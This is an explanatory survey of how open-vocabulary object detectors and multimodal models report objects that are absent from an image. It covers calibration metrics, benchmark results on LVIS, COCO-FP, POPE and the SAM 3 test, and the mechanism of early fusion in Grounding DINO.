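# Overconfidence and underconfidence in object detectors and vision-language models asked for objects that are not present

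## What counts as overconfidence when the object is not there?

An object detector takes an image, draws a box around each object it finds, and labels each box with a name and a confidence score. For a long time developers fixed the list of names before training, so a detector built for eighty classes could report only those eighty. Two newer kinds of system lift that limit. An *open-vocabulary detector* takes an image and free text and returns boxes for whatever the text names. A *multimodal model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text, sometimes with box coordinates.

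An *absent-object prompt* asks for something that isn't in the picture. A detector should respond by drawing no box, and a vision-language model should answer "no", but both sometimes report the object anyway. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, show a photograph of a golden retriever in which Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, confidently marks a "tractor". That box is a *false detection*, and so is a vision-language model's claim that an absent object is present.

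How much a false detection matters depends largely on its confidence score. An alarm system may ignore a falsely detected tractor with a score of 0.05 but act on one with a score of 0.90. Roughly, a system is overconfident when its scores are higher than its past accuracy justifies, and underconfident when they are lower. A precise definition needs care because that accuracy changes with how often people ask for absent objects.

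### Boxes, scores and thresholds

For each object it reports, a detector returns a class label, a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, and a box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes the box by the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height. A box counts as right only if its label matches the human annotation and it is close enough to the box the annotator drew. The usual measure of closeness is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. That detection would be right with a cut-off of 0.5 but wrong with a cut-off of 0.75.

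A detector usually produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores, so the user sets a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. Raising the threshold tends to improve *precision*, the share of the remaining boxes that are right, but reduce *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds. The choice of threshold can also determine whether a false detection of an absent object is kept. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased the drain hole from a picture and asked the detector OWLv2 to find it. OWLv2 put no box where the drain hole had been, but it labelled another opening, the bubbler hole, as a drain hole with a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 removes this false detection, but a threshold of 0.1, which is among the officially recommended settings, keeps it.

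Researchers often summarize a detector by its *average precision* (AP), the area under the curve that precision and recall trace as the threshold is lowered. But AP doesn't help them choose a threshold. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that every detector they tested had its highest AP at a threshold of zero, which keeps all the low-scored boxes.

The detector uses text prompts to pick labels. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The user supplies a *query set*, a list of names such as "dog" and "tractor". A text encoder turns each name into a vector, a long list of numbers, and an image encoder does the same for each candidate region of the picture. The software then computes the similarity between each region and each name, often as the cosine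 of the angle between the two vectors. Each region gets the name with the highest similarity, and that similarity, rescaled, is its score. Some designs also mix image and text features before this comparison. According to *WeDetect* (2025), this improves the alignment between words and image content, but the detector must then process the picture again for every query.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the named object is in the picture. If the query set contains only "tractor", then "tractor" is the best available name for the dog. The output is empty only when every score falls below the threshold or, in the many open-vocabulary detectors that include a built-in "background" vector, when the regions match that vector better than any name. An empty output has no confidence score, so a detector can report 0.9 confidence that a tractor is present but can't report any confidence that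 one is absent.

### The same request to a multimodal model

A multimodal model has more ways to answer, and testers must decide beforehand which count as right. The simplest question is yes-or-no, such as "Is there a tractor in this image?" A model can also return coordinates for the tractor, or decline to give them because it finds none. Guo and colleagues, who study removed parts, offer three options (the item is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible) and require the model to write out its reasoning before choosing.

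Some questions assume that the object is present. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test set of 258 pairs of a true object and a visually confusable false one, includes both plain existence questions and spatial questions with a false premise. A spatial question might be whether the tractor is to the left or the right of the fence, when there is no tractor. A second language model grades the replies and accepts one only if the tested model rejects the absent object or refuses the forced choice, so "to the left" and "to the right" are both wrong.

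The main difference between a multimodal model's "no" and a detector's empty list is that the "no" is an answer in its own right, and it can be both highly confident and correct. The model's *stated confidence* is the certainty it gives, in words or as a percentage, when asked. Researchers can also calculate a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to its output words. To compare multimodal models with detectors, they can convert every score to confidence that the object is present, so a "no" at 90% becomes 0.10.

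### Ways for an object to be absent

The most common case is a real category that is missing from one image, as the tractor is from the dog photograph. The absence of a "tractor" label is not enough to test this, because annotators may not have looked for tractors. LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 classes, therefore lists for each image some classes that annotators have confirmed are not visible, called *verified negatives*. Ruis and colleagues prompt detectors with these classes one at a time, so they can count every box above the threshold as false. The *background false positive rate* is the number of these false boxes per prompt. It can exceed 1 because one prompt can produce several boxes.

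Other prompts name a thing that exists nowhere, so nobody needs to check the image to know the object is absent. The text encoder still turns a nonsense string into a vector, which the detector compares with the image as it would any other name. Miller and colleagues added such strings, including "braxl", to the query set as decoys, so that a region closest to a decoy could be rejected as unknown. Nonsense words are limited as a test of false detections because no picture of a braxl exists, so nobody can measure how the detector scores one that is present.

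The missing object can also be part of something otherwise in full view, such as the engines of an aeroplane. *MissingBench-Verified* contains 118 such images, most edited with the image model Nano Banana 2 and the rest by hand with an eraser tool, and people checked every edit. Guo and colleagues, who built it, argue that removed parts are harder for models than ordinary absences, because training data probably includes many bathrooms without toothbrushes, whereas an aeroplane without engines contradicts almost everything models have learned about aeroplanes. Each edited image also has an unedited version, so the same question can be asked about the same scene with the part present and with it absent.

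### Objects that are present but that nobody named

Older research covers the reverse case, where the object is in the picture but its name is not on the list. In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) show that Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector whose training images contained no sheep, labelled sheep as cows and horses with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%. They distinguish objects that appeared unlabelled in the training images, which the detector learned to ignore, from objects that never appeared there, and they attribute open-set errors to the latter.

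The terminology is confusing, partly because three of the terms begin with "open". Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) try to clarify it in *Open-set object detection*. In *open-set* detection, the system should find unknown objects and mark them as unknown rather than assign them to known classes. In *open-world* detection, the system also receives new classes in stages and has to learn them without forgetting the old ones. *Out-of-distribution* detection is narrower, and only re-sorts objects that the detector has already found into known and unknown. *Open-vocabulary* means that the user can name any class at the time of use. The term implies nothing about what happens to objects the user leaves out, which *OOVDet* (2026) labels "out-of-vocabulary".

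Miller and colleagues (2024) argue that even a detector trained on internet-scale data still meets unknown objects, because its query set limits it. They count an object as unknown whenever its name is missing from that set, however many examples the detector saw in training. Putting every word in the dictionary into the query set does not help, because they found that larger sets led to more misclassifications.

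A single false detection often involves both an unnamed object and an absent-object prompt. If a detector draws a box around the golden retriever and labels it "tractor", the dog is the unnamed object, "tractor" is the absent-object prompt, and the box is an error on both counts. Miller and colleagues use this overlap in their test. They run each image of COCO, a standard dataset with 80 labelled classes, once with all the class names and once with only the names of classes that are not in the image, so every prediction in the second run is an error. The two problems still call for different responses, because someone studying unknown objects wants the dog found and marked "unknown", while someone who asked for a tractor wants an empty list.

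### Calibration and how to measure it

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and results. If a system makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a classifier as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, define the two ways of failing: a model is overconfident if its accuracy is below its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is above it. On a plot with confidence along the bottom and the observed share of right answers up the side, a calibrated detector follows the diagonal. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), a study of detectors for self-driving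 cars, reads a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and one above it as underconfidence.

The usual one-number summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

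Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of about 0.90 and 75% of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of about 0.60 and 65% are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The system is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

A detector needs a different version, because "accuracy" has no clear meaning for it. There is no fixed list of questions to be right or wrong about, only the boxes it chose to return. Küppers and colleagues therefore put precision in the place of accuracy. In their definition, if 100 boxes have a score of 0.9, then 90 of them should be right, in label and in overlap. With confidence alone as the basis for sorting the set of boxes D into bins Dₘ, the *detection expected calibration error* (D-ECE) is

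D-ECE = Σₘ (|Dₘ| / |D|) × |prec(Dₘ) − conf(Dₘ)|

Their full version also sorts boxes by position and size, because they found that calibration got worse towards the edges of the image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists four variants and gives the very large number of bins as the drawback. Küppers and colleagues used five bins for each of the five quantities, which makes 3,125 bins in total, and many will be nearly empty.

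D-ECE depends on every choice about which boxes to count and which of them are correct. Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 19.2% for an uncorrected Faster R-CNN when they required an IoU of 0.6, and 32.5% when they required 0.75. The scores were the same, but more boxes counted as errors under the stricter rule. The score threshold also affects D-ECE. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They prefer measures that also test whether the score reflects how well the box fits. One existing measure, the localisation-aware error (LaECE), compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) still uses both LaECE and D-ECE, with 25 bins each.

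D-ECE leaves out objects that the detector misses altogether, because a missed object has no box and therefore no score. For this reason, Küppers and colleagues say that calibration against recall is impossible from a detector's output alone. A detector can therefore be badly underconfident about an object and score it below the threshold, and its D-ECE will not reflect this.

### When every box is wrong

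When the prompted object is absent, no box can match it, so precision is zero in every bin and each bin's gap equals its average confidence. The D-ECE is therefore the mean score of the false detections. LaECE reduces to the same quantity within each class, because its precision term is also zero. A detection cannot be underconfident here, since no score is below zero. Kuzucu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rearranging the formula. Within a bin, a correct box contributes its score minus 1 and a false box contributes its score, so the ideal score for a false box is 0 and any higher score is overconfident.

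The mean score of false boxes can mislead on its own. If 100 prompts for absent objects yield 90 false boxes at 0.15 and 10 at 0.70, the mean is about 0.21. Raising the threshold to 0.30 removes the 90 weak boxes, which is a clear improvement for anyone using the detector, but the mean score of the remaining boxes rises to 0.70. The detector is then more than three times worse by D-ECE. Any figure for confidence on absent objects therefore needs to be reported with the number of false boxes.

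A score above zero on an absent object need not be a mistake. Suppose a detector gives 0.30 to a thousand blurry shapes and 300 of them turn out to be tractors. Its scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet it will appear overconfident by 30 points if we evaluate only the 700 shapes that weren't tractors, and underconfident by 70 points if we evaluate only the 300 that were. Every detector that is less than certain shows such gaps when its scores are separated by the correct answer. A gap on absent objects is therefore expected, and the useful measures are its size and how far scores on absent objects fall below scores on present ones.

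### How the mix of prompts changes the verdict

Guo and colleagues (2017) define calibration using a probability over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For a detector that takes text, each input is an image and a prompt, so calibration depends partly on the prompt writer's habits, including how often they ask for objects that aren't there.

Suppose a crude detector answers every prompt with one box and always scores it 0.40. The box is right 80% of the time when the object is present and never when it is absent. Because there is only one score, ECE can be computed without binning. The University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* defines ECE for such cases as a sum over the distinct scores, where each score v contributes its frequency times the absolute difference between v and the share of right answers at v. If a is the share of prompts that name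 absent objects, the detector's accuracy is 0.80 × (1 − a) and its ECE is |0.80 × (1 − a) − 0.40|.

| Prompts naming absent objects | Accuracy | Confidence | Measured calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | underconfident by 40 points |
| One in four | 60% | 40% | underconfident by 20 points |
| Half | 40% | 40% | apparently perfect |
| Three in four | 20% | 40% | overconfident by 20 points |
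| Nine in ten | 8% | 40% | overconfident by 32 points |
| All | 0% | 40% | overconfident by 40 points |

The detector is the same in every row. Its confidence is 40 points too low on present objects and 40 points too high on absent ones, and the two errors cancel when the test has equal numbers of each. An even split is unfortunately a natural choice, and any benchmark that pairs each picture with an edited copy and pools the results will have one.

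In real use, the split between prompts for present and absent objects can be far from even. Ruis and colleagues note that images in standard detection datasets almost always show at least one of the classes in question, while in security or medical imaging, images without a target are much more common than those with one. Searching many images for one object raises the share of absent-object prompts further. If a robot looks through 50 stored pictures for a mug that appears in one of them, 49 of the 50 prompts are for an absent object. If each of those 49 has an independent 1% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

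Detectors can also return more than one box per prompt, and D-ECE is computed over boxes rather than prompts. Suppose the crude detector returns two boxes when the object is absent and one when it is present. If prompts are split evenly between the two cases, two thirds of its boxes come from prompts for absent objects. Precision drops to about 27%, and the detector that looked perfectly calibrated is overconfident by 13 points.

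The crude detector's scores can be corrected for a known mix of present and absent objects. If nine in ten prompts name absent objects, replacing every 0.40 with 0.08 makes the detector perfectly calibrated, but a score that is always 0.08 doesn't help a user tell whether the object is there. The correction also works only for that mix. At an even split, the new scores are 32 points too low. A second detector is also right on 80% of present objects, but gives a score of 0.80 when the object is present and 0.05 when it is absent. Because its scores separate present objects from absent ones, its overall gap never exceeds 5 points, whatever the mix.

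Calibration therefore needs separate figures for present and absent objects, along with a measure of how well the scores tell the two apart. The common measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If the positive cases are prompts for present objects and the negative ones are prompts for absent objects, the crude detector gets 0.5, the value for guessing, and the second detector gets 1. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how many negative cases the test contains. If a threshold keeps 95% of the correct boxes and 10% of the false ones, precision is 90% with 100 boxes of each kind, but 51% with 100 correct boxes and 900 false ones. Miller and colleagues (2024) rely mainly on precision–recall curves for this reason,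 since anyone who deploys a detector has to deal with the number of false boxes it produces. A precision figure means little without the number of negatives in the test.

Some recent tests already report results for present and absent objects separately. On the unedited pictures of *MissingBench-Verified*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the part as visible in 98.3% of cases. On the edited ones, it recognised that the part was missing in 44.1%. Pooling the two results would give 71% and hide the difference. For robots, *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) reports *specificity*, the share of absent-object queries to which a system correctly returns nothing. Specificity was 9% when a language model searched stored captions without looking at the images again, 68% when the segmentation model SAM3 checked every stored observation,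 and 78% when a retrieval step first narrowed down what SAM3 checked. The exhaustive search did worse than the narrower one because each extra observation gave the detector another chance to detect something that wasn't there.

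## How often do open-vocabulary detectors report objects that are not there?

Researchers usually compare open-vocabulary detectors by their AP on COCO and LVIS. Both tests include absent objects, since no photograph contains every class on either list. But a detector can score well on both and still return several false boxes when a user asks for a single object that isn't in the image.

### Why COCO and LVIS scores hide the problem

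Nearly every image in the two datasets shows a labelled object, so a long list of class names in the prompt tends to include something that matches the picture. Ruis and colleagues note that common training set-ups even filter out the few images without a labelled object. They found that a false "tractor" detection usually disappears once the prompt also names something visible, such as the grass around the dog. Adding more absent objects to the prompt didn't have this effect.

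*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which introduces Meta's model for finding and outlining objects from short phrases, reports a result that fits this pattern. Two older detectors, Grounding DINO and LLMDet, performed much better with many phrases in each prompt (30 in one of the tests) than with one. Someone who only wants to find a tractor will type just that word, and so get the worse performance.

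AP can also stay high despite many false boxes, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Suppose a detector finds all 10 tractors in a test set and scores each at 0.9, but also draws a box scored 0.5 in each of 1,000 pictures without a tractor. Its AP is 1, the maximum, because every correct box ranks above every false one, yet a user with a threshold of 0.4 gets 1,000 false tractors. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds that COCO's scoring software smooths the precision–recall curve, so false boxes lower AP only if they outscore some of the correct ones. Carion and colleagues consider AP a poor guide to practical use for a related reason, and in their own test they count only boxes that score above 0.5.

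A test that leaves out absent objects can miss a complete failure. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026), which adapts Meta's model to find structural defects such as cracks, warns that fine-tuning only on prompts that have a match in the image improves accuracy on the trained categories but makes the model lose its ability to tell one prompt from another. None of the ten metrics in the study's main results would reveal this, because they all use prompts for objects that are present.

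### Counting false boxes one prompt at a time

Ruis and colleagues built a test of absent objects from existing LVIS images. They prompt the detector with one class at a time, using both classes known to be in each image and classes verified to be absent. When the detector is prompted with an absent class, there is therefore no other name in the prompt that could match an object in the image. Using one class at a time also removes a source of noise, because some detectors' results vary a lot with the number and order of names in the prompt.

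The tester computes AP as usual from the boxes for present classes, and the background false positive rate from the boxes for verified negatives. Finally, the tester raises the score threshold until the false positive rate falls to a chosen value, discards the boxes for present classes that score below the new threshold, and computes AP again.

Suppose a detector returns 500 false boxes for 1,000 absent-object prompts, a rate of 0.5 per prompt. To reach a rate of 0.05, the tester must raise the score threshold until only 50 false boxes remain. If that takes a threshold of 0.62, it also removes every correct box scoring below 0.62, and AP falls. A detector that scores all its correct boxes above its false ones would lose no correct boxes. AP at a fixed rate therefore measures how well the scores separate present objects from absent ones. It doesn't measure calibration, because halving every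 score would leave the result unchanged.

Ruis and colleagues describe a rate of 0.75 as a false detection in 75% of the images that lack the object, but that is true only if no prompt produces more than one false box. If each failed prompt produced three false boxes, a rate of 0.75 would mean failures in 25% of those images.

Their AP without any limit on false boxes also isn't comparable with published LVIS scores, because it uses prompts only for objects that are present. The ordinary LVIS score also penalises false boxes for objects verified as absent. Leaving out absent objects raises a detector's score, though not always by much. On LVIS, SAM 3's AP was 52.4 out of 100 in the ordinary test and 54.7 when Carion and colleagues kept only the present objects. The gap is probably larger for detectors that are worse at rejecting absent objects.

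### The results on LVIS

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, LLMDet Swin-B, the middle of three LLMDet sizes, produces an average of 2.4 false boxes per prompt for an object that is not in the image. Its average precision (AP) is 0.466 when these false boxes are not counted. Reducing them to 0.01 per prompt, or one per 100 prompts, requires a threshold so high that AP drops to 0.047.

The table gives results for seven of the nine detectors that Ruis and colleagues tested without any remedy, separated by design. *Early fusion* detectors use attention to mix image and text features before they score boxes, while *late interaction* detectors compare the two only at the end. "Swin-T", "Swin-B" and "Swin-L" are image encoder sizes, from small to large.

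| Detector | Design | AP, no limit on false boxes | AP at a rate of 0.25 | AP at 0.05 | AP at 0.01 | Share of AP left at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet Swin-L | early fusion | 0.488 | 0.340 | 0.218 | 0.113 | 23% |
| LLMDet Swin-B | early fusion | 0.466 | 0.218 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 10% |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | early fusion | 0.407 | 0.257 | 0.148 | 0.076 | 19% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | early fusion | 0.396 | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 9% |
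| GLIP Swin-T | early fusion | 0.333 | 0.257 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 35% |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | late interaction | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.274 | 79% |
| YOLO-World L | late interaction | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 | 77% |

Limiting false boxes almost reverses the ranking. Without a limit, the three best detectors in the table all use early fusion, and YOLO-World comes last. When the false-box rate is limited to 0.01, OV-DINO is first and YOLO-World second. Grounding DINO falls from 0.396 to 0.037, while OV-DINO falls only from 0.349 to 0.274. A user who can tolerate one false box for every four absent-object prompts may still prefer LLMDet Swin-L, which scores slightly higher than OV-DINO at that rate (0.340 against 0.336).

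A larger image encoder doesn't reliably help. At a rate of 0.05, LLMDet Swin-B does slightly worse than the smaller Swin-T (0.125 against 0.140), although Swin-L does better than both.

The two designs also make different kinds of mistakes. LLMDet Swin-T labelled a pair of skis as a parakeet. The errors that Ruis and colleagues report for late-interaction detectors are ones a person might make, such as labelling a Labrador as a cocker spaniel or an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern.

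These results are strong evidence that the early-fusion detectors in the test separate present from absent objects poorly. They are weaker evidence about early fusion in general, because the results table includes only two late-interaction detectors, and detectors differ in their training data as well as their structure. The distinction between the two designs is also not entirely clear. Ruis and colleagues class YOLO-World as late interaction, but Liu and colleagues describe it as fusing image and text features.

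Researchers who used these detectors as tools noticed the same difference. *SpurLens* (2025), a project that looks for misleading visual cues in image datasets, found that Grounding DINO produced many false boxes with fairly high confidence. YOLO-World gave very conservative scores and often missed objects, and OWLv2 fell between the two. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO works well when the object is known to be in the picture but is otherwise prone to false detections. For one dataset, that project switched to OWLv2, accepting more missed objects in exchange for fewer false detections. The two projects found the problem independently, but neither gives a rate of false boxes per absent-object prompt.

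### Common words, rare words and nonsense

Ruis and colleagues found the same average number of false boxes for everyday words, which detectors meet constantly in training, as for more obscure ones. They split the LVIS classes into 57 that also appear in COCO, as a stand-in for common objects, and the remaining 1,146. Both groups averaged 2.3 false boxes per class per image, though the spread was somewhat wider for the COCO classes, with a standard deviation of 0.81 against 0.55. The average is close to LLMDet Swin-B's 2.4, but the paper doesn't name the detector or threshold used, so the result may not hold for every model.

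False detections seem to depend more on the image than on which absent object the prompt names. The number of false boxes per absent-object prompt rose with the number of medium-sized and large objects in the image. The correlation was moderate, at 0.34, and accounts for about 12% of the variation. Ruis and colleagues think it may understate the true relationship, because annotators didn't label every large object in LVIS. They interpret the result to mean that the detector proposes boxes around prominent objects whatever the prompt is, then labels them with the absent object's name.

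Detectors also draw false boxes with high confidence when prompted with whole phrases unrelated to the image. Ruis and colleagues give examples of this but no separate rate for phrases.

No one appears to have systematically tested open-vocabulary detectors with invented or impossible objects. Miller and colleagues used nonsense strings such as "braxl" only as decoys, so their results don't show how often a detector would report a braxl when asked for one. Guo and colleagues came closer with edited pictures of unusual things, such as an aeroplane without engines, but their prompts name ordinary parts.

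Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, come closest to testing a detector with nonsense prompts. They gave Grounding DINO short descriptions of tumours, seeds and diseased patches of leaf to mark, and also tried irrelevant descriptions. The detector returned several boxes for "lorem ipsum", a dummy text, in pictures of coffee leaves, and for "blue mask" and "pink stain" in other images that contained neither. Many of these boxes covered most of the picture, and a box around the entire image often had one of the highest scores. The false boxes generally scored higher than the correct boxes did when the description fitted.

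This is evidence that Grounding DINO can report objects that are not there, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Mumuni and Mumuni plotted their results and gave no rate. For most datasets they set the threshold at 0.18 or 0.20, which lets through many low-confidence boxes. Medical scans and close-ups of leaves are also unlike the photographs in COCO and LVIS. Another of their irrelevant prompts, "straight edge", might well describe something in an image.

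### False detections in ordinary detectors

Detectors with a fixed list of classes also report things that aren't there. Liu and colleagues measured this two years before the LVIS test, with a dataset they call COCO-FP, for "false positives". They searched ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 categories, for photographs that contain none of COCO's 80 classes but might fool a detector trained to find those classes.

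First they removed every category that overlapped with a COCO class or could be confused with one by definition, such as "compass", which resembles COCO's "clock". This left about 600 categories. They then ran Co-DETR, one of the most accurate COCO detectors, on 50 pictures from each category and dropped the categories in which it drew few or no boxes. From the rest they kept only pictures in which Co-DETR drew a box with a score above 0.3, and checked each by hand for COCO objects.

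Finally, they kept at most 100 pictures per category, choosing the highest-scoring ones. When the detector mistook several categories for the same object, they kept only the worst category. For example, it mistook koalas, sea lions and dugongs for bears, so they kept only the dugongs. They added the resulting 3,772 pictures, in 50 categories, to COCO's 5,000 validation images.

None of the added pictures contains any of the objects the detectors are asked to find, so any fall in AP comes from false boxes. The table shows AP50, which is AP on a scale of 0 to 100 with an IoU cut-off of 0.5. Liu and colleagues list these versions of the three open-vocabulary detectors as never trained on COCO.

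| Detector | Type | COCO | COCO-FP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | fixed classes | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |
| YOLOv9-E | fixed classes | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | fixed classes | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| DINO | fixed classes | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| YOLO-World-X | open vocabulary | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 |
| GLIP-L | open vocabulary | 68.2 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | open vocabulary | 64.4 | 60.3 | 4.1 |

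Many of YOLOv9-E's false boxes had high scores. The added pictures lowered its stricter AP, which is averaged over several IoU cut-offs, from 55.6 on COCO alone to 50.2. When Liu and colleagues removed the boxes scoring above 0.3 on the added pictures, the AP rose to 54.5. Most of the loss therefore came from boxes above 0.3, a threshold that a user might reasonably choose.

These drops don't measure a typical error rate, because Liu and colleagues selected pictures that had fooled one detector. That makes the dataset harder than a random sample of photographs without COCO objects. Detectors that don't take text also make false detections. RT-DETR, which has no text prompt, dropped more than any of the three open-vocabulary detectors in the table.

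Users of an open-vocabulary detector may be able to reduce false detections by telling it what else might be in the picture. Liu and colleagues tried this by adding the names of the 50 ImageNet categories to the 80 COCO names. They concluded that it wasn't particularly helpful, though their figures for Grounding DINO Swin-T are more mixed. With the extra names, its AP50 was 61.4 on COCO and 60.2 on COCO-FP, so the added pictures lowered it by only 1.2 points instead of 4.1. But the longer prompt had already lowered AP50 on the ordinary images by 3 points, which cancelled the gain. Naming the real object did seem to suppress false boxes, as Ruis and colleagues found with the grass. Liu and colleagues also caution that Grounding DINO may give anomalous results with the extra names.

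### Why Grounding DINO looks better on POPE

Grounding DINO loses less than YOLO-World on COCO-FP, although it does far worse on LVIS. A second test by Ruis and colleagues shows a similar contrast. It adapts POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions that other researchers designed for multimodal models, about whether an object is in a COCO photograph. Ruis and colleagues replaced each "yes" with the boxes that COCO's annotators had drawn, and counted any box a detector drew for a "no" object as false. They computed AP at fixed rates, as they had for LVIS.

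On this version of POPE, limiting the rate to 0.01 lowers Grounding DINO Swin-T's AP from 0.546 to 0.293. That is 54% of its AP with no limit, compared with 9% on LVIS. AP on POPE falls much further for the other early-fusion detectors, from 0.590 to 0.177 for LLMDet Swin-T, from 0.552 to 0.107 for MM-Grounding DINO, and from 0.507 to 0.092 for GLIP.

Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The photographs can't explain it, because LVIS uses the same ones as COCO. They say Grounding DINO trained on COCO and so learned suitable scores for COCO's 80 classes on these images, but that this learning doesn't carry over to the many other classes in LVIS. If they are right, a developer can train a detector to reject chosen objects but can't expect it to reject others as a result.

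However, Liu and colleagues list the Swin-T version of Grounding DINO among the detectors that never trained on COCO, and say that only the larger Swin-B version did. The two groups may have used different releases. If they used the same one, Grounding DINO's good result on POPE needs another explanation. MM-Grounding DINO and LLMDet both have higher AP than Grounding DINO when false boxes are not limited, so its AP doesn't suggest special familiarity with COCO either.

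The same detector, on the same photographs, looks fairly sound for 80 classes and very poor for 1,203. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a detector only on familiar objects can't assume that it will reject the unusual ones that users of an open-vocabulary system can type.

### A larger test with harder phrases

The most extensive recent test is the one that came with SAM 3. Carion and colleagues paired images with short phrases, including many "hard negatives", which are phrases for absent things that a model could easily believe to be there. To measure whether a detector correctly decides that an object is present, whatever the quality of its boxes, they use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

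MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of present objects that the detector reports and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of absent objects that it reports and rejects. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A detector that reports all 100 present objects but also 80 of 100 absent ones scores 0.33.

On the part of the test that three people annotated independently, Grounding DINO Swin-T scored 0.15, LLMDet Swin-L 0.21, OWLv2 0.46 and SAM 3 0.82, while humans scored 0.94. Grounding DINO and LLMDet scored low even though Carion and colleagues gave them 30 phrases at a time, which had improved their performance. DINO-X, a newer commercial relative of Grounding DINO, scored 0.38. This is consistent with examples from Ruis and colleagues, in which the newer commercial models in this family still make confident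 false detections, such as labelling a red panda as jenga blocks, despite much more training on absent objects.

The older detectors rank in the same order as in the LVIS results, with OWLv2, a late-interaction model, well ahead of the two early-fusion models. SAM 3 did best in this test, even though it also mixes text into the image features before it draws boxes, as the early-fusion models do.

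The MCC doesn't show how much of a low score is due to false detections. A detector that reports no absent objects but misses 80 of 100 present ones scores 0.33, the same as one that finds every present object but reports 80 of 100 absent ones. SAM 3 also had an advantage, because Meta used the same process to produce its training data and much of the test, while the older detectors had not been trained on such data. The older detectors scored even lower on unusual material. On underwater pictures from the FathomNet collection, Grounding DINO scored 0.00, OWLv2 −0.01 and LLMDet 0.04, so their answers about whether an object was present were little or no better than guessing. SAM 3 scored 0.86 on the same pictures.

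## Why do some detectors find a match for any word?

Ruis and colleagues trace the false tractor detection to the layers in which detectors such as Grounding DINO and LLMDet mix text with image features. They argue that when "tractor" is the only word in the prompt, every part of the dog photograph has to take in some information about tractors, which the detector later treats as a sign that a tractor is there. The arithmetic of the mixing step is easy to check. It is less certain how the mixture leads to a high-confidence box, and YOLO-World and OV-DINO, the two detectors used for contrast, also mix text and image features.

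### From photograph and prompt to scored box

OWLv2 uses late interaction, the simpler design. It encodes the picture and the prompt separately and compares them only at the end, so a dog in the picture gets the same vector whether the user types "tractor", "dog" or "braxl". If that vector is far from the "tractor" vector, the dog gets a low score for "tractor".

Early fusion has more stages. In Grounding DINO they run as follows:

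1. An image network and a text network separately turn the photograph and the prompt into vectors.
2. A "feature enhancer" mixes the two. According to *Grounding DINO* (2023), it has several layers, and each contains cross-attention in both directions, so image regions take in information from the words and the words take in information from the image.
3. The detector compares the mixed image features with the text and keeps the 900 positions that fit it best, as starting points for boxes.
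4. A decoder refines each starting point. In every decoder layer the candidate object draws once more on the image and then on the text, as *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024) describes.
5. One output head predicts the box. Another computes the similarity between the candidate and every *token* of the text, a token being a word or a piece of one. *ReferDINO* (2025), which builds on Grounding DINO to follow objects through video, uses the highest of these similarities as the score.

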